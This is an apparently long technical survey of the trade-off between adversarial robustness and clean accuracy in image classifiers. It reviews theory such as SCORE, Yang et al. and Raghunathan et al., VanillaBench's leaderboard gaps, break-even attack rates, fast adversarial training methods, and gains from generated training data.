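In the strip example, moving an input by ε also changes its right answer. Pang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) that the usual definition of robust error penalises a model for following such changes correctly. Suppose the true probability that a picture shows a cat is 90%, and for a slightly altered picture it is 70%. A model that reports 90% and 70% is right, but under the usual definition it should report 90% for both. Training with that definition therefore teaches the model to understate real differences in probability.

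They propose a different measure, the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

$$R_{\text{usual}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]\qquad R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

KL measures how far the model's probabilities, *p*<sub>θ</sub>, are from the true ones, *p*. The usual error compares the model's output for the altered input with the truth for the original input, while SCORE compares it with the truth for the altered input. A model whose probabilities match the true ones everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so perfect accuracy and perfect robustness coincide.

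Nobody knows the true probabilities around a real picture, so developers cannot minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues proved that, if an ordinary distance replaces KL, SCORE and the usual error differ by at most a constant *C*, the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Pushing the usual error below *C* then does harm, because it makes the model smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional example with *C* of about 0.12, SCORE began to rise once the usual error fell below that value during training. They therefore replaced KL with squared distance in existing training methods. The resulting models, trained with an additional million artificially generated pictures, reached the top ranks of RobustBench.

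How much of the conflict on images this explains depends on the size of *C*. Researchers choose a small budget so that the right answer will be equally certain everywhere within it. If they succeed, *C* is zero and the two definitions are the same.

A successful attack can also count as harmless under SCORE. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the shifted weak features are good evidence for the wrong label, so a model whose outputs match the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero. But the attacker has made the model misclassify an input whose actual label never changed. Someone defending a system cares about the actual label, so for them SCORE does not remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

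### How far apart real classes are

Real classes might be so far apart that no allowed change could move a picture from one to another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this on four image datasets by measuring the distance from each training picture to the nearest one with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 was about 54 steps apart on the scale of 255. An attacker can usually change each pixel value by at most 8 steps, and so can make two pictures identical only if they start within 16 steps of each other. The classes in the other three datasets were also well beyond an attacker's reach of each other, once the researchers set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

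Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class that has the nearest member. If an attacker moves an input by less than *r*, it stays within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the answer doesn't change. They conclude that the trade-off on images is "not intrinsic" and blame current training methods. They note that in the artificial task the bell curves of the two classes overlap, and that the attacker can move an input by at least the distance between their centres.

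The theorem concerns every input that could occur, but Yang and colleagues measured only the pictures in the datasets. They acknowledge this, and it weakens their conclusion considerably. A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and robust. Random points with thousands of coordinates are nearly always far apart. With that task's 10,000 weak features, any two inputs almost certainly differ by more than 1 in at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. A classifier built using the test pictures themselves could be perfectly accurate and robust on them, but that does not mean anyone could learn such a classifier from the training pictures.

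Their training experiments point to the same difficulty. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its training pictures and 83.5% of new ones. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. The network had become robust on its training pictures, and most of the loss in accuracy under attack appeared on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped somewhat. In one TRADES setting, it raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and barely changed clean accuracy.

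### Losing accuracy when a perfect predictor exists

Raghunathan and colleagues object that the earlier proofs assume either that no classifier is both accurate and robust or that the model is too simple to represent one. People recognise the altered pictures, so such a classifier does exist, and large networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels. Raghunathan and colleagues show that clean error can still rise, because the training data are finite.

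Their simplest example has three features. With convenient numbers, let the true rule be *y* = 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>3</sub>, without noise. The training set holds a single input, (0, 0, 1), for which *y* is 2. An allowed change turns it into (1, 1, 0), for which the right answer is still 2. Many sets of weights fit these data, and the learning method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

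| Training data | Learned weights | Error, *x*<sub>2</sub> varies as much as *x*<sub>1</sub> | Error, *x*<sub>2</sub> varies more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input only | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Original and altered input | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 11 |

The true weights are (2, 0, 2). Adding the altered input halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second, which was correct before. The last two columns give the average squared error on clean inputs. In the third column, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> both have an average square of 1, and adding the altered input lowers this error. In the fourth, *x*<sub>2</sub> has an average square of 10, so the error in the second weight outweighs the improvement in the first, even though every training label is correct.

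The general result has the same two parts:

$$\text{error}_{\text{ordinary}}-\text{error}_{\text{with altered inputs}} = v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

Here *v* is the part of the true rule that the model learns from the altered inputs, *w* is the part it still has not learned, and Σ describes how the features vary across the population. The first term is never negative, but the second can be, because learning one part of the rule can distort the rest. In the fourth column *v* is (1, 1, 0) and *w* is (1, −1, 0), so the terms are 11 and −18. Their total is −7, which means that error rises by 7, from 4 to 11. With enough varied training data, the model learns the whole rule, so *w* is zero and error no longer rises.

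Experiments on the effect of more data give mixed results. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. They infer that it could vanish with unlimited data, which is an extrapolation from a dataset with only 50,000 training images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when examples were scarce, but that a loss appeared as the training set grew. A theoretical result by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, allows for both patterns. With a small attack budget, the gap first widens and then closes, but with a budget large enough to change the right answer, it remains however much data is added.

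Robust self-training is a remedy that uses unlabelled data. The developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. A second model then trains on both sets, with one penalty for wrong answers on clean inputs and another for answers that change under attack. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear rules without noise, the second model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. In the fourth column of the example, the method gives weights of about (1.82, 0.18, 2) and an error of 0.36. It still requires the same answer for the altered input, but it puts little weight on *x*<sub>2</sub>, where a mistake would increase the error most. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data because the method relies on information about how the features vary. *Adversarial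 Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier paper on the same idea, reports that self-training removed most of the gap in a small curve-fitting problem.

Adding unlabelled data is only a partial remedy for neural networks. With 500,000 unlabelled images, Raghunathan and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its robust accuracy against PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so the clean accuracy gap between the two methods fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both used the extra images.

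The result also depends on the threat model. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the image, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### Data and parameters as the price

If an accurate and robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, robustness may require more data and larger models rather than a loss of accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes drawn from bell curves in *d* dimensions. In the case they chose, one example is enough for good clean accuracy. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), robust accuracy needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to √*d*. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 49 times as many values as a 32-by-32 one, so this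 minimum would be seven times as large. With unlimited data the conflict disappears, but in the task of Tsipras and colleagues it remains.

Robust learning can require more data than ordinary learning even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves lower bounds on the number of examples robust learning needs in this setting, in cases where the number needed for ordinary learning does not depend on the dimension.

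Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a similar result for model size. In classical theory, a model can fit *n* training examples exactly with about *n* parameters. They proved that a smooth fit, in which small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, needs about *n* × *d* parameters, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that is roughly 150 million parameters instead of 50,000, ignoring constant factors. A model that large can fit the data smoothly, but training isn't guaranteed to find such a fit.

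The proof assumes isoperimetry, which roughly means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that on other distributions a number of parameters proportional to *n* may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended the original law from squared error to common classification losses.

### From chosen distributions to real tasks

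One artificial task was enough for Tsipras and colleagues to show that ordinary training does not always produce robustness, however much data it uses, and that accuracy and robustness are not always compatible. Their theorem does not establish how large the conflict is for photographs, because the size depends on *p*, which they chose. With *p* = 0.999, the strong feature alone gives 99.9% standard and robust accuracy, so robustness lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. For photographs, the equivalent of *p* would be the best accuracy achievable from robust features alone, which nobody has measured.

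People can label pictures without being misled by tiny changes, so their accuracy is a rough lower limit on the best accuracy a robust classifier could reach. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human performance is therefore consistent with robustness causing a small unavoidable loss at the very top of the accuracy range, but hard to reconcile with a large loss on pictures that people find easy.

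The proofs that a perfect classifier exists don't provide a practical way to train one on photographs. Both the proofs of conflict and the proofs of compatibility also require a stated set of allowed changes. Jailbreaks have no such set, so none of these proofs applies directly to chatbots.

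## How much clean accuracy robust image classifiers give up

The proofs don't establish how much accuracy robust classifiers lose on photographs, so researchers have to measure it. Mądry and colleagues made two of the early measurements in 2017. On MNIST's handwritten digits, their network had 99.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 98.8% after adversarial training. The attacker could shift every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a far larger budget than 8/255. A one-step attack left the ordinary network with 6.4% accuracy and the robust one with 95.6%, and their strongest attack cut the robust network to 89.3%. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points on MNIST, compared with 7.9 points on CIFAR-10.

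Their results tables give the robust networks' clean accuracy, but the ordinary networks' accuracy appears only in the text. Bunzel complains that later papers rarely report an ordinary network's accuracy at all. A company that reads about a robust model with 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether it would lose two points of accuracy or ten by choosing that model over an ordinary one.

### VanillaBench

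Bunzel built VanillaBench in 2026 to measure the accuracy gap between each of the 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards and several ordinary ("vanilla") models. Some of the ordinary models' accuracies come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results. Others are for models with the same architecture (network layout) as the robust model, or a similar one.

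The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. The last column includes only models for which Bunzel found an ordinary accuracy for exactly the same architecture.

| Leaderboard | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
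| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

The gap is smallest under the ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit, which Bunzel attributes to the weaker attacker. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit.

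The most robust model on each leaderboard loses less than the average model does:

| Leaderboard | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.60% | 75.28% | −5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −3.99 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% | −20.95 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% | −12.20 |

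All four use MeanSparse, an operation added after adversarial training that flattens small variations inside the network. Flattening them can also mislead attacks that follow gradients. RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers the top CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse has 93.68% clean accuracy and a best-known robust accuracy of 73.71%, both slightly higher than with it. The adapted attack also lowers the top CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. VanillaBench uses only the AutoAttack figures, which makes these models look about two points more robust than they are but doesn't affect the gaps in clean accuracy.

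### Which ordinary model to compare with

How much clean accuracy a robust model appears to give up depends on the ordinary model it is compared with. For example, RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard includes a robust WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width. Its clean accuracy is 73.85%, which is 22.2 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-100 model (96.08%), 17.1 below the median one (90.95%), and 6.9 below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 (80.75%).

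Adversarial training can't be responsible for the whole 22.2-point gap, because 15.3 of those points are the difference between two ordinary models. Comparing models with the same architecture gives a better estimate of what adversarial training does to a network. But a company that can obtain the best ordinary classifier and afford to run it would give up 22.2 points of clean accuracy by deploying this robust one instead.

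The median depends on which results people submitted. Papers with Code lists 105 ordinary ImageNet results, ranging from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the low ones include models given only one or a few examples per class. The best ImageNet model is 8.4 points ahead of the median, so comparing robust models with the median instead of the best model nearly halves the average gap. The two CIFAR datasets have only 20 to 22 results each, so a few additions could shift the median.

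Bunzel also tried leaving out ordinary models trained on extra data, but this filter is unreliable. The best ImageNet figure, 91.00% with or without the filter, comes from CoCa. The filter should have removed CoCa, because its developers pretrained it on an enormous collection of images from outside ImageNet.

Each robust model can also be compared with the best ordinary model published up to the same year. The gaps are almost the same as with the best ordinary model of any year, because the CIFAR records date from 2020 or earlier and the ImageNet record from 2022. The early entries are doubtful, because VanillaBench lists 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy as of 2018, but Mądry and colleagues had reported 95.2% for an ordinary network in 2017.

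Against this baseline, the average gap on ImageNet fell from 25.0 points for robust models published in 2019 to 13.7 for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 12.4 to 8.1 over the same years, largely because of more training data and computation.

### How far to trust the figures

Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these matches are proxies, which use a related architecture because the model's own has no published ordinary accuracy. Some of the proxies are poor. On CIFAR-10, the large WideResNet-70-16 is paired with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10, also much smaller than the 70-16, reaches 96.0%. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably do better than its stand-in, so VanillaBench probably understates the gap for robust models of that type.

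On CIFAR-100 the proxies err in the other direction and overstate the gap. Bunzel states that the top model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task with a tenth as many classes. The same mistake explains the largest matched gap on the leaderboard, 34.48 points, since RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy and the two figures again add up to 95.34%. The mistake inflates the average gap of 17.47 points. The ten exact matches average 13.96 points and don't depend on that baseline, so they are the better estimate for CIFAR-100, though ten models are a small sample.

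Every robust model is less accurate than the best ordinary model, so Bunzel's conclusion that the gap is "universally negative" is true of that comparison. But two robust models in the tables slightly exceed their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit and by 0.39 on ImageNet. Bunzel also mentions a third in the text, the top ℓ<sub>2</sub> model, which is 0.17 points ahead of the same doubtful WideResNet-40-8 proxy. Every exact match under the ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit shows a loss of at least 0.84 points. The ImageNet baseline is an exact match, but where an ordinary model had both an original and an improved training recipe, Bunzel used the original, so a robust model trained with newer techniques may have had an advantage unrelated to robustness.

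The averages also include defences that don't work. Four of the 98 models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard keep less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack. One of them, a small network with 90.84% clean accuracy and 1.35% robust accuracy, has the smallest clean-accuracy gap among the exact matches there, 2.18 points. At the other extreme, a five-layer network designed to be provably robust has 44.73% clean accuracy, 54.77 points below the best ordinary model.

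Several of Bunzel's figure captions contradict the tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. Another lists clean accuracies of 79% to 95% for the CIFAR-100 models, but their mean in the tables is 66.61%. The captions also put the ImageNet baseline at 93.58%, which is higher than the best result in the tables. The tables are more trustworthy because their highest and lowest values match the accuracies on RobustBench.

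VanillaBench has no robust models from after 2024, and it apparently misses an important one from that year. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported beating the previous record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points, with a very large model trained on web-scale data. The gap in clean accuracy on ImageNet may now be different for the best robust models.

### When the trade pays

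RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under AutoAttack. One robust version of the same architecture has 92.44% and 67.31%. Suppose each classifies 10,000 pictures:

- If nobody attacks, the ordinary model makes 522 errors and the robust one 756, so robustness causes 234 extra errors.
- If an attacker alters every picture, the ordinary model gets none right and the robust one 6,731.

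Each extra error on clean pictures therefore buys about 29 correct answers under attack. Now let an attacker alter a share *q* of the pictures, chosen at random. If the robust model loses *c* points of clean accuracy and gains *r* points of robust accuracy, the two models make equally many errors when

$$(1-q)\,c = q\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{c}{c+r}$$

Here *c* is 2.34 and *r* is 67.31, which gives *q* = 3.4%. The robust model makes fewer errors overall if an attacker alters more than about one picture in 30.

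The result depends on which ordinary model is the baseline. The next table compares the same robust model with different ordinary models, on the assumption that each of them, like the first, gets nothing right under attack.

| Ordinary model | Clean accuracy | Extra clean errors per 10,000 | Break-even share of attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench | 94.78% | 234 | 3.4% |
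| WideResNet-28-10 in VanillaBench | 96.00% | 356 | 5.0% |
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 99.50% | 706 | 9.5% |

The first two rows describe the same architecture. The 1.2-point difference between them probably reflects differences in how the models were trained, and it increases the apparent loss of clean accuracy from robustness by half.

Earlier robust models were worthwhile only if attacks were far more frequent. RobustBench's entry for Mądry and colleagues' method has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. It breaks even with RobustBench's ordinary model in overall accuracy when an attacker alters 15% of pictures. The average robust model on ImageNet also breaks even at about 15%, if its matched ordinary model scores zero under attack.

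Few products face attacks on one input in 30, let alone one in seven. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker usually picks the errors that do the most damage. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, *r* is multiplied by 100, and the break-even share in the first comparison falls to about one picture in 2,900. A company that sorts holiday photos would still choose the ordinary model, but one that screens uploads for banned images might choose the robust one.

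Robustness is less valuable when an attacker can retry. Someone who needs to get only one banned image past a filter can submit five different altered images. If the outcomes are independent, a model with 67.31% robust accuracy classifies all five correctly only 14% of the time. Robustness would also be less valuable if another defence gave up less clean accuracy. An ordinary model with a detector for altered images could keep most of its clean accuracy, though it would fail against an attacker who also fools the detector.

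A user's ordinary pictures may also differ from the clean test set. In one demonstration, Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 pictures. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. One of the three was only 5.1 percentage points behind the ordinary network on clean pictures but 43.3 points behind in fog. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. A developer therefore has to know the conditions in which a product will be used before choosing a value for *c*.

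### What leaderboards reveal about the cause

Across the leaderboards, more robust models tend to lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98. The ten most robust models on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet leaderboards also have higher clean accuracy than the rest. The most robust models have higher clean accuracy because they also used more data, larger networks and newer training methods. When Zhang and colleagues varied only the weight on robustness in TRADES, clean accuracy fell as robust accuracy rose.

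Matching the architecture removes only one of these differences. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-28-10 models with nearly equal robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 63.89% and 63.38%. Their clean accuracies are 93.69% and 87.50%, which are 2.3 and 8.5 points below VanillaBench's baseline of 96.0%. Because the two are about equally robust, most of the second model's loss must come from something else, such as its training method or data. Both models were trained on millions of synthetic images, and neither RobustBench nor VanillaBench provides a model trained on the same images without adversarial training. If those images would also have improved such a model, even the 2.3-point loss understates how much adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

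A single leaderboard entry can disprove a claim that robustness at some level always lowers clean accuracy by a given amount. But the leaderboard cannot establish the smallest possible loss, because researchers who submit to RobustBench compete on robust accuracy and have little reason to preserve clean accuracy if doing so would drop them a few places. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, researchers have to train two models with the same architecture, data and tuning effort, and attack the training inputs of only one.

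## Closing the accuracy gap with more data and training compute

Each step of PGD during training takes about as much computation as the weight update that follows. Training against a *K*-step attack therefore takes about *K* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or eight times as much for seven steps and eleven times for ten, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training for Free!* They report that one CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with seven-step adversarial training. For adversarial training on ImageNet, one earlier group had used 53 graphics processors and another had used 128, more than most organisations could afford.

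Later methods removed much of this extra computation. The accuracy gap has also narrowed, but mainly because researchers used more data, larger networks and longer training.

### Cheaper attacks during training

One backward pass can supply two gradients, one for changing the weights and one for changing the pixels. Standard adversarial training computes them in separate passes. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues takes both from the same pass and updates the weights and the attack together. A single update makes only a weak attack, so the method trains on the same batch *m* times in a row, and the attack grows stronger with each repeat. The developer then goes through the whole dataset only 1/*m* as often, which keeps the total work constant. Their CIFAR-10 results were:

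| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, 2 repeats | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With eight repeats, the free method produced a network as robust as one from PGD training and took no longer than ordinary training. But the network's clean accuracy was still nine points below that of an ordinarily trained network, so removing the extra computation did not narrow the accuracy gap.

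Free adversarial training is free only compared with a slow ordinary training run. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that it needed more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can finish in minutes, and two days on ImageNet, where ordinary training can finish in hours. The paper returns to a one-step attack, which takes roughly twice the compute of ordinary training, and starts each attack from a random point near the original image.

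One-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, often within a single pass through the training data. At the same time, its accuracy against the one-step attack used in training rises sharply, sometimes above its accuracy on clean inputs. A developer who tested the network only with that attack would think it was extremely robust.

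A random start doesn't reliably prevent this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it fails when the attack budget is larger. In one of their comparisons, one-step training ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack and ten-step training with 50.48%. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the average change to the picture smaller, and disputed the earlier explanation that it makes the attacks more varied. A one-step attack assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, which is closer to true for smaller changes.

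In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network they had trained at a budget of 8/255, using one-step changes of different sizes. It resisted changes of 6/255 but often failed at 2/255. The network had learned the right answer at about the distance where the training attack always landed, but had become fragile at shorter distances. PGD finds those nearer points because it takes smaller steps.

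The SORA method adjusts the size of the attack's single step during training. It compares the gradients before and after the step, both of which training computes anyway. If they differ a lot, the straight-line assumption is poor and the next attack takes a shorter step. SORA also varies the step at random from one pixel value to the next. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue, it reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 35.5% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, an earlier one-step method, reached 74.9% and 1.9%. The gap was smaller on a hundred-class version of ImageNet, where SORA scored 57.3% and 18.6% and N-FGSM scored 49.4% and 15.5%.

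Teymourian and colleagues attribute much of this to variety in the attacks, but their test of SORA's components better supports the explanation from 2020. On PathMNIST, removing the random variation changed accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points, while removing the step-size adjustment cut it from 45.6% to 17.2%.

SORA also criticizes many fast methods for needing different settings for each dataset and network, since finding those settings takes compute too. If ordinary training takes one unit of compute, a one-step run takes about two and a ten-step run about eleven, so a developer who needs six one-step runs to find working settings has saved nothing over a single ten-step run. SORA used the same settings in all its experiments.

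For a comparison on equal terms, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty fast methods. They trained the same type of small network, a ResNet-18, for 100 passes through the data with each method and allowed no extra pictures. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |
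| LIET (one-step) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| GAT (one-step) | 85.1% | 49.2% | 2,876 |
| Plain one-step | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| ELLE (one-step) | 77.8% | 32.5% | 2,943 |

The best fast methods therefore came within about a point of PGD's robustness and took roughly 40% as long. ELLE's robust accuracy was low on average and had a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, presumably because at least one run collapsed. Some fast methods kept clean accuracy high by giving up robustness. On CIFAR-100, SSAT had 66.8% clean accuracy but only 18.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

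Adversarial training also takes a lot of memory, especially for large networks. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) started from a pretrained network with 85 million weights and adversarially trained only the 3.6% that had the largest gradients during a trial round of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the result was as robust as adversarially training every weight (41.6% against 41.2% accuracy under AutoAttack). Peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 gigabytes, but training time didn't change because the method still computed all the gradients. Clean accuracy fell from 96.3% before adversarial training to 85.0% when all the weights were trained and 82.6% when only the selected ones were, so training fewer weights widened the accuracy gap.

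The same experiments offer some evidence that robustness is partly distinct from ordinary accuracy. Only 31% of the selected weights were also among those with the largest gradients on unattacked pictures. Training the weights with the largest gradients on unattacked pictures gave 25.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.4% for the selected set. But the two properties are far from fully separate. Setting the 5% of weights most important for robustness to zero in a fully trained network cut accuracy under attack from 43.6% to 3.7% and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%.

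### The gap when only the attack differs

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, provide the controlled comparison that leaderboards lack. They trained the same ResNet-18 on the same CIFAR-10 pictures five times and changed only the attack budget used in training:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
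| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |

Adversarial training at the full budget lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.0 points. The first two points of that loss came with a 20.5-point gain in accuracy under attack, but the last 4.4 came with a gain of only 6.5. A larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, lost 9.0 points instead of 11.0 on CIFAR-10, and 18.1 instead of 19.8 on CIFAR-100. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it lost 10.0 points, compared with 8.9 for the smaller network. A larger network alone therefore doesn't reliably reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

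### Unlabelled and generated pictures

The theoretical results on sample size suggested that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They took 500,000 unlabeled images, ten times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set, from the large collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They used robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier guesses the missing labels, and their WideResNet-28-10 reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

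That network used extra real pictures, which a developer may not have for another task. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) generated the extra pictures instead in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They trained a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into new pictures, on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and used it to make 100 million more. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) repeated the approach with a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. For a baseline without extra data, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture with standard adversarial training in *Robust Alignment*. The last column below compares each network with the 96.0% accuracy that VanillaBench lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10.

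| Extra pictures | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wang, Ye and colleagues | 87.5% | 51.0% | −8.5 |
| 500,000 real | Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 59.5% | −6.3 |
| 100 million generated | Gowal and colleagues | 87.5% | 63.4% | −8.5 |
| 20 million generated, newer model | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 92.4% | 67.3% | −3.6 |

The 100 million generated images raised robust accuracy 12 points over the baseline without lowering clean accuracy. The newer diffusion model improved both clean and robust accuracy with a fifth as many images, so image quality matters as well as quantity. With 50 million images and a larger network, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy.

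These gains require more work and compute from the developer, who has to train the diffusion model, generate and label millions of images, and run adversarial training long enough for the model to learn from them. Twenty million images is 400 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

An ordinary network might also have gained from the same resources. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap shrank even when both networks got the same extra real pictures, partly because an ordinary network has little accuracy left to gain on CIFAR-10. The same limit applies to generated pictures. Even if they raised the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 from 96.0% to 100%, the gap to the network that scores 92.4% would be 7.6 points, slightly less than the gap without extra data.

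Pan and Yao also worry that enough generated pictures may blur the boundary between training and test data and make robustness look better than it is. A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set can't copy the test pictures, but it can generate many pictures like them, because the test set consists entirely of CIFAR-10-like pictures. A network trained on these generated pictures may be less robust on photographs from elsewhere, and the standard score would not show this.

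### How far scaling can go

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how much further this approach could improve robustness. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the number of training pictures and the quality of the generated ones. The formulas showed that earlier record holders had used computation inefficiently. By balancing network size and data better, the researchers beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less per answer.

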